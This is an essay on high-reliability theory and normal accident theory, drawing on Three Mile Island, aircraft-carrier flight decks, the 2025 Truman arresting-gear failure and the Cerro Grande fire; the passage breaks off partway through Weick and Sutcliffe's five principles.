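# High-reliability theory and the early detection of unforeseen failures

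## Why some theorists trust early detection over foresight

High-reliability theory is a body of ideas in organizational research about how people can run dangerous technology for years with far fewer serious accidents than its dangers would suggest. Its central claim is that an organization can stay safe without foreseeing every way its technology may fail, provided its members notice small deviations early and stop them fast. The theory grew out of fieldwork in the 1980s on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. Hospitals have since adopted parts of it, and developers of artificial intelligence now face the same problem of guarding against failures they can't fully foresee. The theory's main rival, normal accident theory, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them.

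In this debate, foresight means identifying a particular way of failing before it happens. Detection means noticing that something has begun to go wrong, whether or not anyone predicted it. Containment means stopping a detected failure before it does serious or irreversible harm. A smoke alarm detects a fire whether it began in a toaster or in the wiring, and a fire door contains it regardless of the cause.

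### Hazard analysis and the problem of completeness

Before a system goes into operation, engineers practise foresight through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. An analyst can take each part in turn and ask what would happen if it broke, or start from a harm, such as an explosion, and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers then respond to each hazard they have identified, for example with a redesign, a barrier, an alarm or a procedure.

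The list often feeds into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, for example that a plant can run at a certain power without releasing more than a certain amount of radiation. Narrower claims support it, each about one hazard and the measures against it, and tests, calculations and operating records support those. A reviewer can check every claim and its evidence, but it is much harder to check that no hazard is missing, because evidence that one hazard is under control has no bearing on a hazard that nobody listed.

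The number of combinations an analyst would have to check grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3.9 million groups of four. An analyst who spent one minute on each triple would need about 2,700 hours, well over a working year. Doubling the parts to 200 roughly quadruples the pairs, to 19,900, and multiplies the triples by about eight, to 1.3 million. These counts don't include differences in the order and timing of failures, or the multiple ways in which most parts can fail.

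These figures measure the size of the search, and most of the combinations they include are harmless. Engineers can dismiss large blocks of them at once because the parts share no power supply, pipe or room, but each dismissal rests on an assumption about what can affect what. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow described how such an assumption failed on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, on the Mississippi near New Orleans. The ship grazed a sunken wreck, which cut open a cargo tank just where it adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and reached the seal around a shaft that ran through to the engine room, where it evaporated and caught fire. The ship's design did not connect the cargo tank to the engine room, so someone checking the intended connections would have had little reason to consider the two together.

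Engineers may not need a complete list of causes, though. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) grants that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but points out that nobody needs to list every cause of sinking to put lifeboats on a ship. Each added part multiplies the possible causes, but the harmful outcomes may be few. An engineer who knows those outcomes can prepare for them, and can often rule out a whole class of accidents by removing the dangerous material or separating the parts.

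Hazard analysis may also help with the failures it misses. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* examines the rare, unlucky combinations of events that cause accidents even in well-tested and well-analysed systems. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a form of hazard analysis that attaches probabilities to failures. The paper recommends repeating it several times, more to make people better at responding to events the analysis left out than to get the numbers.

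### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow recalled that a request for a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had turned his attention from power within organizations to the structure of the systems they run. *Book Review*, an account of Perrow's book for an Ohio University course, describes the accident. Two pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days before. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. With no heat leaving the reactor, pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let coolant out, as it should have, but then stuck open. The light on the control panel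 showed only that the valve had received the order to close, so the operators thought it was shut. All of this took thirteen seconds. Later, following standard procedure, the operators cut back the emergency water that was cooling the core.

Perrow traced accidents like this to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not expect. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare.

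According to Perrow, people often can't understand the interactions in a complex system for some critical period, either because they can't see them or because they don't believe what they see. On one burning tanker, a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions, and gave up on that part of the ship because they wrongly believed that the oil was still producing explosive gas. The explosions came from three nearly empty gas cylinders stored just inside the door, which had burst in the heat.

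Tight coupling creates a different and less obvious difficulty. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can wait, change the order of steps or find a substitute. Perrow argued that in a tightly coupled system, designers must think of most of the buffers and backups in advance. If he is right, an operator may detect an unforeseen failure but have only the remedies that designers planned. Perrow allowed for exceptions. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

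Perrow argued that these two properties create a dilemma about authority. Unexpected interactions call for local discretion, because the people at the equipment must be free to diagnose a strange problem and set the manual aside. But when a system is also tightly coupled, it needs central control, since a wrong move in one place spreads at once to others and there is no time to confer. He classified systems by both properties, using "linear" for interactions that follow an expected and visible sequence.

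| Interactions | Coupling | Some of Perrow's examples | Where authority should lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tight | Dams, power grids, rail transport | At the centre |
| Linear | Loose | Most manufacturing, the post office | Either will do |
| Complex | Loose | Universities, mining, research firms | With the people on the spot |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, military early warning | Both at once |

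Perrow wrote that the last group needs both discretion and obedience, but that "we could not find a way to have both." He added that the categories are matters of degree, and that most interactions are linear even in complex systems.

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means backup parts, people or checks meant to work when the first ones fail. Perrow thought this often made matters worse, because each backup is one more part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues repeat one of the best examples, from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added there for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they think Perrow was wrong to treat redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and these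 measures often reduce complexity. Perrow moved some way in this direction. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he proposed breaking systems into units joined by monitored links, which would make them somewhat less efficient. He later told IEEE Spectrum, in *A Career That's No Accident*, that nuclear plants could be safer than he had once thought.

*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that Perrow still believed normal accidents were inevitable, whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. This claim is hard to test. By 2012 Perrow was reserving the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone had tried very hard to be safe. That excluded Chernobyl, and also Fukushima, where the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Accidents at badly run plants therefore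 don't support the theory, and a well-run plant's clean record doesn't count against it because an accident may simply not have happened yet.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky also started from the fact that people cannot foresee everything, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest." A Cato Institute review of the book called this distinction commonplace in writing on risk management, under various names. Wildavsky added an argument that societies rely much too heavily on anticipation.

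Wildavsky (1979) had already made much of that argument four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He objected to a rule he saw gaining ground, that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, he wrote, because one hypothetical danger after another has to be ruled out, and people can imagine endless dangers, far more than have actually appeared. Money and attention devoted to imaginary dangers are then unavailable when a real one arrives.

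He also argued that people anticipate risks from experience or from theory, so if experience is too dangerous to allow, only theory is left. A good hazard analysis draws heavily on past failures, so forbidding the trials that produce small failures will make the next analysis worse.

The argument is strongest where trials are small and scattered. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, describes Wildavsky's ideal as many people trying new things on a small scale, so that some fail or get hurt and everyone else learns from it. A large reactor doesn't fit this ideal well, because a single error there can harm people who took no part in the trial.

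In his book, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy. The 1979 letter calls for a balance, with anticipation for the most likely or most dangerous evils and resilience for the rest, and warns that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover."

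That rule is sensible for dangers somebody has already thought of. It helps less with the others, because nobody can classify an unforeseen hazard as recoverable or unrecoverable. The best an engineer can do is estimate how bad the worst outcome could be, whatever the cause, from how much energy, poison or explosive the system holds. This is the lifeboat argument again, and it means a policy of resilience still needs a good deal of foresight about outcomes.

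### The high-reliability claim

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that could easily have failed catastrophically but had not. Its founders were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had turned to studying technology and politics. Karl Weick, a psychologist of organizations then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group was troubled by a series of catastrophes in which organizations seemed to be at fault, including the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India.

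The group differed from Wildavsky on trial and error. Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization, which Roberts reprints, include a reluctance to learn the main task that way, for fear that the first error will be the last trial. Such an organization has to learn from drills, close calls (events that could have ended in serious harm but did not), and weak signals (small, ambiguous signs of trouble that are easy to dismiss when they appear). Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed these habits of attention into five principles.

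The strongest version of the high-reliability argument is that nobody can list every route to disaster, but many routes pass through an early stage at which something looks slightly wrong. A person who knows the system's normal state well can notice this without knowing the cause. If that person has the authority and some slack to act, the organization can often stop the trouble while it is still small. This does not require people to be unusually clever or free of error. Scott Sagan, who later wrote the best-known case against the theory, summarized it as the belief that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties," in a passage quoted in the online essay *High reliability organizations*.

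High-reliability theory also offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Roberts reports that in the organizations the group studied, decisions followed the hierarchy during routine work but moved in an emergency to whoever had the most expertise, whatever their rank. Central control and local discretion could coexist because they applied at different times. It is unclear whether people could make that switch within the thirteen seconds of an accident like Three Mile Island, and Perrow would have doubted it.

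The Berkeley researchers did not reject planning either. In a 1991 passage that Dulac and colleagues quote, La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and yet "fear being lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency." On this view, detection supplements thorough foresight by catching what foresight missed.

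Dulac and colleagues use the same passage to argue against the theory. If the staff know nearly everything about the technology, they argue, then it isn't interactively complex in Perrow's sense, and we can learn little from its good record about systems that are. They make the same argument about coupling, saying that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors with carefully limited contact between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow also thought that better organization and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the whole claim. Spacing aircraft widely takes foresight, but it doesn't require predicting any particular error, and it gives someone time to notice one.

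### Four questions for every case

Whether detection can make up for an incomplete list of hazards depends on whether anyone foresaw the failure, who noticed it, how long that took, and what contained it.

People can foresee a kind of failure and still miss how it will come about. The designers of Three Mile Island installed emergency pumps because they had foreseen the loss of the main pumps, but they had not foreseen that loss combined with closed valves and a misleading light. Noticing a danger is also different from acting on it. The owners of Fukushima had warnings but did not act on them, and better detection alone would not have fixed that.

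Whether a failure is detected early depends on the time available. *Book Review* reports that the closed valves at Three Mile Island were discovered after eight minutes, which would be quick in most workplaces but was slow in an accident that had taken shape in thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the coolant escaped through it.

At Three Mile Island, damaged fuel reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which collected in the containment building around the reactor and exploded. The walls held because the pressure reached only half of what the building could withstand. Its designers had made it that strong in case an airliner crashed into it, since the plant was close to Harrisburg's airport.

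## Aircraft carrier flight decks, where the theory began

High-reliability theory grew largely out of what three Berkeley researchers saw on American aircraft carriers. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two nuclear-powered carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training from their California ports and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third, the *Theodore Roosevelt*. She later wrote that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use to the group, because a researcher needs to know the basics of what is going on before using either. Much of their evidence therefore comes from observation and conversations with sailors of all ranks.

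One senior officer told the researchers to picture San Francisco airport with a single short runway, rocking from side to side, wet with salt water and oil, and staffed by 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aeroplane up close. Aircraft take off and land at the same time, and crews refuel them with the engines running. The group, which was also studying air traffic control and the management of a power grid, judged that carriers worked closest to their limits. Air traffic controllers deliberately keep aircraft five miles apart, but a carrier has no room for such a margin.

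The researchers found that nobody on or off the ship knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, or the order in which they were done. A computer system called ZOG, installed on the *Carl Vinson*, would have worked as intended only if someone had entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran, which the researchers thought close to impossible without a special effort. Manuals described single tasks in detail but rarely how they fitted together. Even sister ships differed, so each crew had to work out how to park aircraft on its deck. Anyone attempting a full hazard analysis of such a ship would have had no complete description to start from.

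### How sailors notice and stop trouble

Crews notice much of what goes wrong by ear. Almost everyone who helps to bring an aircraft aboard talks and listens on several channels at once, and the chatter is barely coherent to an outsider. With time, the researchers realized that experienced sailors monitor it for deviations more than they listen to it, and that they react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit the routine they expect. Several people on different channels follow each critical task, so somebody should catch an error before it does harm, even without knowing what caused it.

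According to Rochlin and colleagues, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck who notices a problem has the authority to suspend flight operations without asking anyone, and in the right circumstances a duty to do so. Superiors may review and even criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't penalize sailors for mistaken calls and often congratulate them in public for correct ones.

Protecting sailors who make wrong calls matters because a halt can be worthwhile even when an accident is unlikely. Suppose a needless halt does a thousandth as much harm as the accident it might prevent. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above one in a thousand, and a sailor who calls a halt near that threshold will be wrong almost every time. If superiors punished wrong calls, sailors would wait until they were fairly sure, and on a flight deck that may be too late.

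The Navy gets this vigilance from high crew turnover. Almost all the sailors on a carrier leave within about forty months, and half the officers leave each year. The researchers expected this turnover to do harm, and in some ways it did. New methods, for example, often disappeared with the people who had thought of them. But it also forced constant training, so nearly everyone aboard was both teaching and learning. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, carried experience from ship to ship and argued for tradition, while young officers arrived with new ideas and questioned it. The researchers believed that this prevented the complacency that comes with a stable routine.

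The evidence that training improves reliability is stronger than the evidence that turnover does. On one carrier, the Navy shortened the training period before deployment by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish learning during a demanding ocean exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. However, they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison. Air traffic control and the power utility both stressed long experience and stable teams, so turnover can't be a general requirement for high reliability, even if the Navy has found a way to benefit from it.

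### Setting the arresting gear

A jet landing on a carrier has only a few hundred feet to stop. Its trailing hook catches a steel cable stretched across the deck, and an arresting-gear engine below brakes the cable as it runs out. The ships in the study had four of these engines, and sailors had to set all four for each landing to suit the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. If the engines are set for a much heavier aircraft, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they are set for a much lighter one, the aircraft may roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Smaller errors may only damage the cable or the aircraft.

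Sailors first identify the aircraft. A separate team in a separate compartment then sets each arresting-gear engine by hand. Others repeat the settings in the control tower and on the platform from which an officer guides the pilot in. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be monitoring the channel.

If twelve people listened independently and each missed half of all errors, all twelve would miss the same error only once in 4,096 times. Real listeners are less independent because they hear the same words, and if the original identification was wrong, the setting may sound right to all of them. Because the teams are separate, one slip usually affects only one engine. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that all four engines could go wrong together only through an error in the tower, where the Navy had added further checks.

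In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the *Enterprise* took its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million arresting-gear settings, with no recorded case of a setting error causing the loss of an aircraft.

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

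The researchers also gave figures for the newer *Carl Vinson* and for the whole fleet. Experienced chiefs and flight-deck officers thought that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the fleet in twenty years. The researchers used this count to estimate an error rate of about one in a million.

| Record | Settings | Serious setting errors | Rate per million settings |
|---|---|---|---|
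| *Enterprise*, to April 1987 | About 1 million | None recorded | Below about 3 |
| *Carl Vinson*, first 70,000 landings | About 280,000 | None that anyone could recall | Below about 11 |
| Whole fleet, twenty years | 6–7 million, implied by the estimate | Six or seven, from memory | About 1 |

The *Enterprise* figure is probably too favourable, because the four settings for one landing depend on the same identification and so are not independent. Counting landings instead of settings gives an upper bound of 12 per million landings, or about one in 83,000.

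The ship's clean record is also less remarkable than it sounds. At the fleet's estimated error rate, a carrier making a million settings would average one serious error and have about a 37% chance of making none, so the *Enterprise* may have been no better than an average carrier with ordinary luck. The fleet estimate is more impressive, although it is based on the memories of a few experienced people.

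Neither figure shows how much detection contributed, because the Navy did not document setting errors that were corrected in time. If sailors set an engine wrongly once in a thousand times and the listeners miss one in a thousand of those errors, the final error rate is one in a million. The rate is the same if sailors make an error only once in 100,000 times and the listeners miss one in ten. The listeners prevent almost every accident in the first case, but in the second the low rate is due mostly to sailors setting the engine correctly to begin with.

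### Learning when an error costs too much

High-reliability organizations avoid learning their main task by trial and error, so they need other ways to learn it. La Porte and Consolini's 1991 explanation of how they do this was partly technical. They wrote that a "drive for technical predictability" had given such organizations relatively stable processes, which their members had come to understand well (quoted in Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

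In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, Weick (1987) argued that accidents happen when a technology is more complex than its operators' understanding of it, and that organizations should close this gap by improving communication and delegating responsibility. He proposed imagination, stories, simulation and other people's experience as substitutes for trial and error. He also wanted organizations to praise reliability, which is easy to overlook because nothing happens when it is achieved.

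Sailors aboard the carriers passed on lessons as "sea stories". The officers who guide pilots in to land had begun to train on simulators. In the room that controlled the movement of aircraft, sailors planned the layout on a model of the deck. One of the researchers tried it and jammed the model so badly that, on a real deck, the crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side. Before a deployment, a crew spent weeks handling single aircraft and many more weeks building up to a crowded deck.

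Carrier crews do learn by trial and error, then, but they do it where an error does little harm. This is close to what Wildavsky recommended. He would also have recognized its limit, which is that trials on the model, or with one aircraft at a time, won't reveal a problem that appears only on a full deck at full speed.

Sailors who learn this way also learn some of other people's work. In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) used the flight deck to develop the idea of a collective mind, a pattern in how people fit their actions together. Each person contributes an action, keeps a picture of how it connects with what everyone else is doing ("representation"), and adjusts the action to suit the whole. The idea helps explain how the listeners notice errors, since a sailor can hear that someone else's setting is wrong only by already knowing what that person should be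 doing at that moment.

### The deck's answer to Perrow's dilemma

Perrow had argued that a complex, tightly coupled system needs local discretion and central control but can't have both. A carrier's formal organization is highly centralized, with a steep hierarchy and strong means of enforcing orders. Rochlin and colleagues found flight operations surprisingly collegial, though they had expected strict adherence to formal rules. People from different units planned the next day's flying largely by arguing and bargaining, in person and by telephone, and appealed to a superior only when they were stuck. One officer called the different ways of organizing "overlays", which the crew added to the formal structure as circumstances changed.

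The researchers thought that rank made this informality possible. Since promotion followed fixed rules and everyone's standing was clear, officers had little to gain by hoarding information or undermining one another. Weick argued more generally that people who share a culture start from similar assumptions, so leaders can let them act alone and still expect their decisions to fit together.

The deck's clearest example of local discretion is that low-ranking sailors can abort a landing, but Leveson and colleagues point out that they can decide in this direction only. Aborting puts the aircraft into a safe state because the sky around a carrier is usually empty, so a sailor can make that decision well without knowing about the wider system. At a busy airport the same action can be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues mention recent near misses in which a pilot broke off a landing and came too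 close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

This seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the carriers. They solve Perrow's dilemma for emergencies in which stopping is safe and everybody knows it. They offer much less guidance for an accident like Three Mile Island, where the operators were free to act but chose wrongly because they misread the plant. The sailors seem to have valued a safe exit highly. Weick wrote that when he and Roberts studied accidents in carrier flight operations, they found that the people who avoided accidents made it a rule never to get into anything without a way out.

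### The engineers' objection

Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organizations can copy the carriers' success by copying their habits. Researchers chose to study these organizations because of their good records, so the studies alone can't show that the habits produced those records. The carriers also had advantages that most organizations lack. Their technology was well understood and changed slowly, with only a few major innovations in nearly 75 years. The researchers went aboard in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying or send aircraft elsewhere if conditions were bad. Leveson and colleagues think no other goal seriously competed with safety, since the purpose of the exercise was to launch and land aircraft safely.

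They also accuse high-reliability theorists of confusing reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either without the other. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, it generated a brief false signal, which engineers knew to be normal. The software, following its requirements, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had performed as specified.

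On a flight deck, a listener who compares an engine setting with the Navy's table of correct settings is checking reliability. If the table had contained a mistake, a dozen people could have confirmed the wrong number, and more checks would not have helped because everyone would have been using the same table.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the carriers had less slack than Leveson and colleagues suggest. Under criteria from Rochlin that Roberts reprints, a high-reliability organization fails if either its performance or its safety slips, so a carrier whose crew stopped flying whenever they felt uneasy would not qualify. The two goals also sometimes conflicted. The Navy packed as many aircraft and spare parts aboard as it could to increase fighting power, and Rochlin and colleagues wrote that a lighter load would have considerably reduced the dangers of moving aircraft around.

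"Well understood" also needs some qualification. Sailors and engineers may have known each machine thoroughly, but nobody knew how all the ship's tasks fitted together. The two sides also disagree about how much the technology changed. Rochlin and colleagues list the angled deck, jets, new landing lights and radar as changes that crews had to master at sea with no books to guide them, while Leveson and colleagues list much the same innovations as evidence of how little had changed. Both descriptions are fair, but a handful of major changes in forty years is slow by the standards of most industries, and the slow pace gave crews time to learn.

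The reply is weakest on the difference between reliability and safety. A sailor with the right to halt operations could in principle expose a mistake in the table by noticing that a correctly set cable was stopping aircraft badly. But the sailor would be responding to harm that had already begun, and the first sign might be a lost aircraft.

### The *Truman* in 2025

A more recent accident is close to a test of whether well-understood technology is enough. On 6 May 2025, the carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost a fighter in the Red Sea when an arresting cable failed during a landing. The crew ejected and survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) traced the failure to a faulty damper in the cable system. It listed the contributing factors as poor maintenance, too few sailors, limited knowledge and insufficient training.

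The investigators found that the system was missing a part that holds a large connecting pin in place, the Associated Press reported. Without it, the pin gradually moved outwards over at least fifty landings until it sheared. Rochlin and colleagues had reported 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment of six to eight months, a pace at which fifty landings take between one and two days. The admiral commanding the *Truman*'s group of ships called the accident "entirely preventable" and said that people at every level of leadership had let the equipment decay.

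The designers had foreseen this failure, since they had included a part to prevent it. Nobody detected it, although there was time to do so. The habits that the Berkeley group admired would not necessarily have helped, because the listeners on the radio channels were checking settings. They could not hear a pin slowly working loose below deck, so someone had to go and look at it.

The case gives high-reliability theorists some support. Arresting gear had been in use for generations, so understanding the technology was not enough to keep it safe once training and maintenance had slipped. Rochlin and colleagues had also warned in 1987 that the Navy was a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready until the situation was "far into the red zone." Seck (2025) reports in *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* that the Navy, in the *Truman* investigation, described an "eroding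 of standards" and a lack of motivation among the sailors who ran the arresting gear.

But the *Truman* was at war, and Leveson and colleagues had predicted that safety would have to compete with other goals in wartime. Its crew had flown almost every day since mid-March while under missile and drone attack, and maintenance staff told investigators that they struggled to keep up with the pace. A week before the cable failed, officers began sharp turns to avoid a missile but did not warn the sailors who were moving a jet in the hangar, and the jet slid into the sea. The investigators put most of the blame for that loss on the jet's brakes. Even so, the officers had lost track of what others on the ship were doing, and Weick and Roberts thought a flight deck depended on that kind of awareness.

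After the cable trouble on the *Truman*, arresting gear also failed on the *Dwight D. Eisenhower* in September 2026, and eight sailors were injured. *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap* (Ceder, 2026) reports the accident, whose cause the Navy was still investigating in October. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy announced that month that it had had 16 aviation accidents and 11 accidents at sea in the most serious class during the fiscal year, the most in a decade. These totals cover the whole Navy and are not adjusted for how much its crews flew and sailed, so they are weak evidence about carriers in particular, but they make it harder to treat the record of 1987 as permanent.

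### What past accidents taught the deck

Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy's written flight procedures "the book of historical errors." The rules forbid actions that have ended badly before, and contain little advice on how to do the job well. The sailors who monitor the channels therefore listen for departures from a routine that earlier accidents helped shape.

The arresting gear shows how much this detection relies on foresight. Long before any particular landing, the Navy knew that a wrong setting could destroy an aircraft, the two ways that would happen, and the right setting for each aircraft. Nobody had to predict why a setting would be wrong on a given day. A sailor might mishear a number, misidentify an aircraft or misread a dial, and the same listeners could catch all three errors. Detection on the deck makes up for an incomplete list of causes, but it depends heavily on a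 good description of normal operation and on knowing which departures from it are dangerous.

Experience can also leave people guarding against hazards that no longer exist. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an army gun crew just before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could say why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man in that position used to hold the horses. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organizations have similar leftover habits, but admits that the Berkeley group would probably have missed them because it knew little about how the organizations used to work.

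For the same reason, the group could say little about what it had taken to make the carriers reliable. It did make one prediction about the Soviet Union, which was then fitting out a large carrier and had no tradition of operating ships like it. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that the Soviet crews would need several rounds of training, each lasting perhaps two or three years, before they could begin to approach Western standards, and that some of them would die in the process unless they were remarkably lucky.

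## The Cerro Grande fire and Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

Carrier crews developed their habits through tasks they repeated thousands of times. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe argued that similar habits would help any organization that has to cope with surprises, and they set out five principles for acquiring them. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) explains the principles through a forest fire in New Mexico, where in their view the people in charge had broken all five.

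### A planned fire that escaped

Land managers in the American West light small, deliberate fires, called prescribed fires, to clear dead wood that would otherwise feed much larger ones. In May 2000, the National Park Service planned one at Bandelier National Monument, a few miles from the town of Los Alamos and its nuclear weapons laboratory. Weick and Sutcliffe give the planned area as 300 acres. The National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry Final Report* (2001) describes a project of about 1,000 acres in three phases. The crew set out to burn only the first phase.

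On the evening of Thursday 4 May, a crew of twenty lit an acre of grass as a test. It burned as expected, so they began the blackline, a strip about three feet wide around the edge of the burn area. Firefighters burn this strip and put out both its edges so that the main fire will have nothing to burn when it reaches the strip. But the inner edge was hard to put out, so Mike Powell, the burn boss, decided to extinguish only the outer edge and let the inner one burn into ground that the Park Service meant to burn later. Around midnight, ten firefighters on loan from another agency seemed exhausted, and Powell sent them down the mountain with five of the Park Service staff, which left six people with a surprisingly active fire.

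At about three in the morning, Powell telephoned the regional dispatch centre to ask for twenty fresh firefighters by seven. In Weick and Sutcliffe's account, the dispatcher replied that he couldn't approve this and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. Powell rang other people he knew and found two who could bring a fire engine. Later, park staff and dispatchers argued about who would pay for a crew. A helicopter arrived at 10.30 without its water bucket, and the crew arrived at eleven. Meanwhile, fire had crossed the line on the east side. Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, had come as an observer and since taken over from Powell. He declared the fire a wildfire at about one in the afternoon.

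Gleason's crews then lit backfires, which burn off the fuel ahead of a fire. This worked until late on Sunday morning, when winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove the fire into nearby canyons and towards Los Alamos. About 18,000 people had to leave. The fire destroyed 235 homes and 39 laboratory buildings, burned 48,000 acres and did about $1 billion of damage before a thousand firefighters stopped it on 19 May. The 100 Fires Project's *Cerro Grande Fire* (2023) puts the area burned at 43,000 acres.

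### Strong responses to weak signals

One of the firefighters recalled that it all started with a band of fire an inch wide, creeping across the line into fresh grass. An inch of fire is hard to spot at night, but a few people can put it out if they see it. By Sunday afternoon the fire was obvious, and it took a thousand people twelve days to stop it. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) describe this as a pattern common to many disasters, in which problems are at first hard to detect but easy to fix, and later tend to become easy to detect but hard to fix.

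People usually react less to a faint sign of trouble than to an obvious one. Powell, for example, noticed that he was short of people, but after the dispatcher put him off, he made a few telephone calls and settled for two. If Weick and Sutcliffe are right, this habit puts the most effort where it does the least good. They recommend strong responses to weak signals, which they admit is counterintuitive and not very heroic.

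To respond this way, people have to notice faint signs and have resources in reserve to deal with them. In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) called this combination collective mindfulness, a shared awareness of fine detail joined to a capacity to act on it. Earlier work from Berkeley had described the conditions in which reliable organizations operate, while the 1999 paper focused on what their members do from moment to moment. In reply to Perrow, Weick and his colleagues argued that mindful people understand more of a complex system and can loosen tight coupling by interrupting events before they go further. They named five processes that produce collective mindfulness, and these became the five principles.

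### The principles applied to the fire

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system, because several small errors may combine. Weick and Sutcliffe list the lapses at Cerro Grande. Four other prescribed fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, the inner edge wouldn't go out, most of the crew left early, and a temporary dispatcher turned down the request for help. Powell dealt with each problem as it came. A burn boss preoccupied with failure would have taken the edge that wouldn't go out as a sign that the plan had underestimated the fire, and would have ordered replacements before sending anyone down the mountain. The Park Service's board largely agreed, finding that Powell should have ordered a new crew as soon as he released the old one, and should have called his own supervisor when the dispatcher couldn't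 confirm one.

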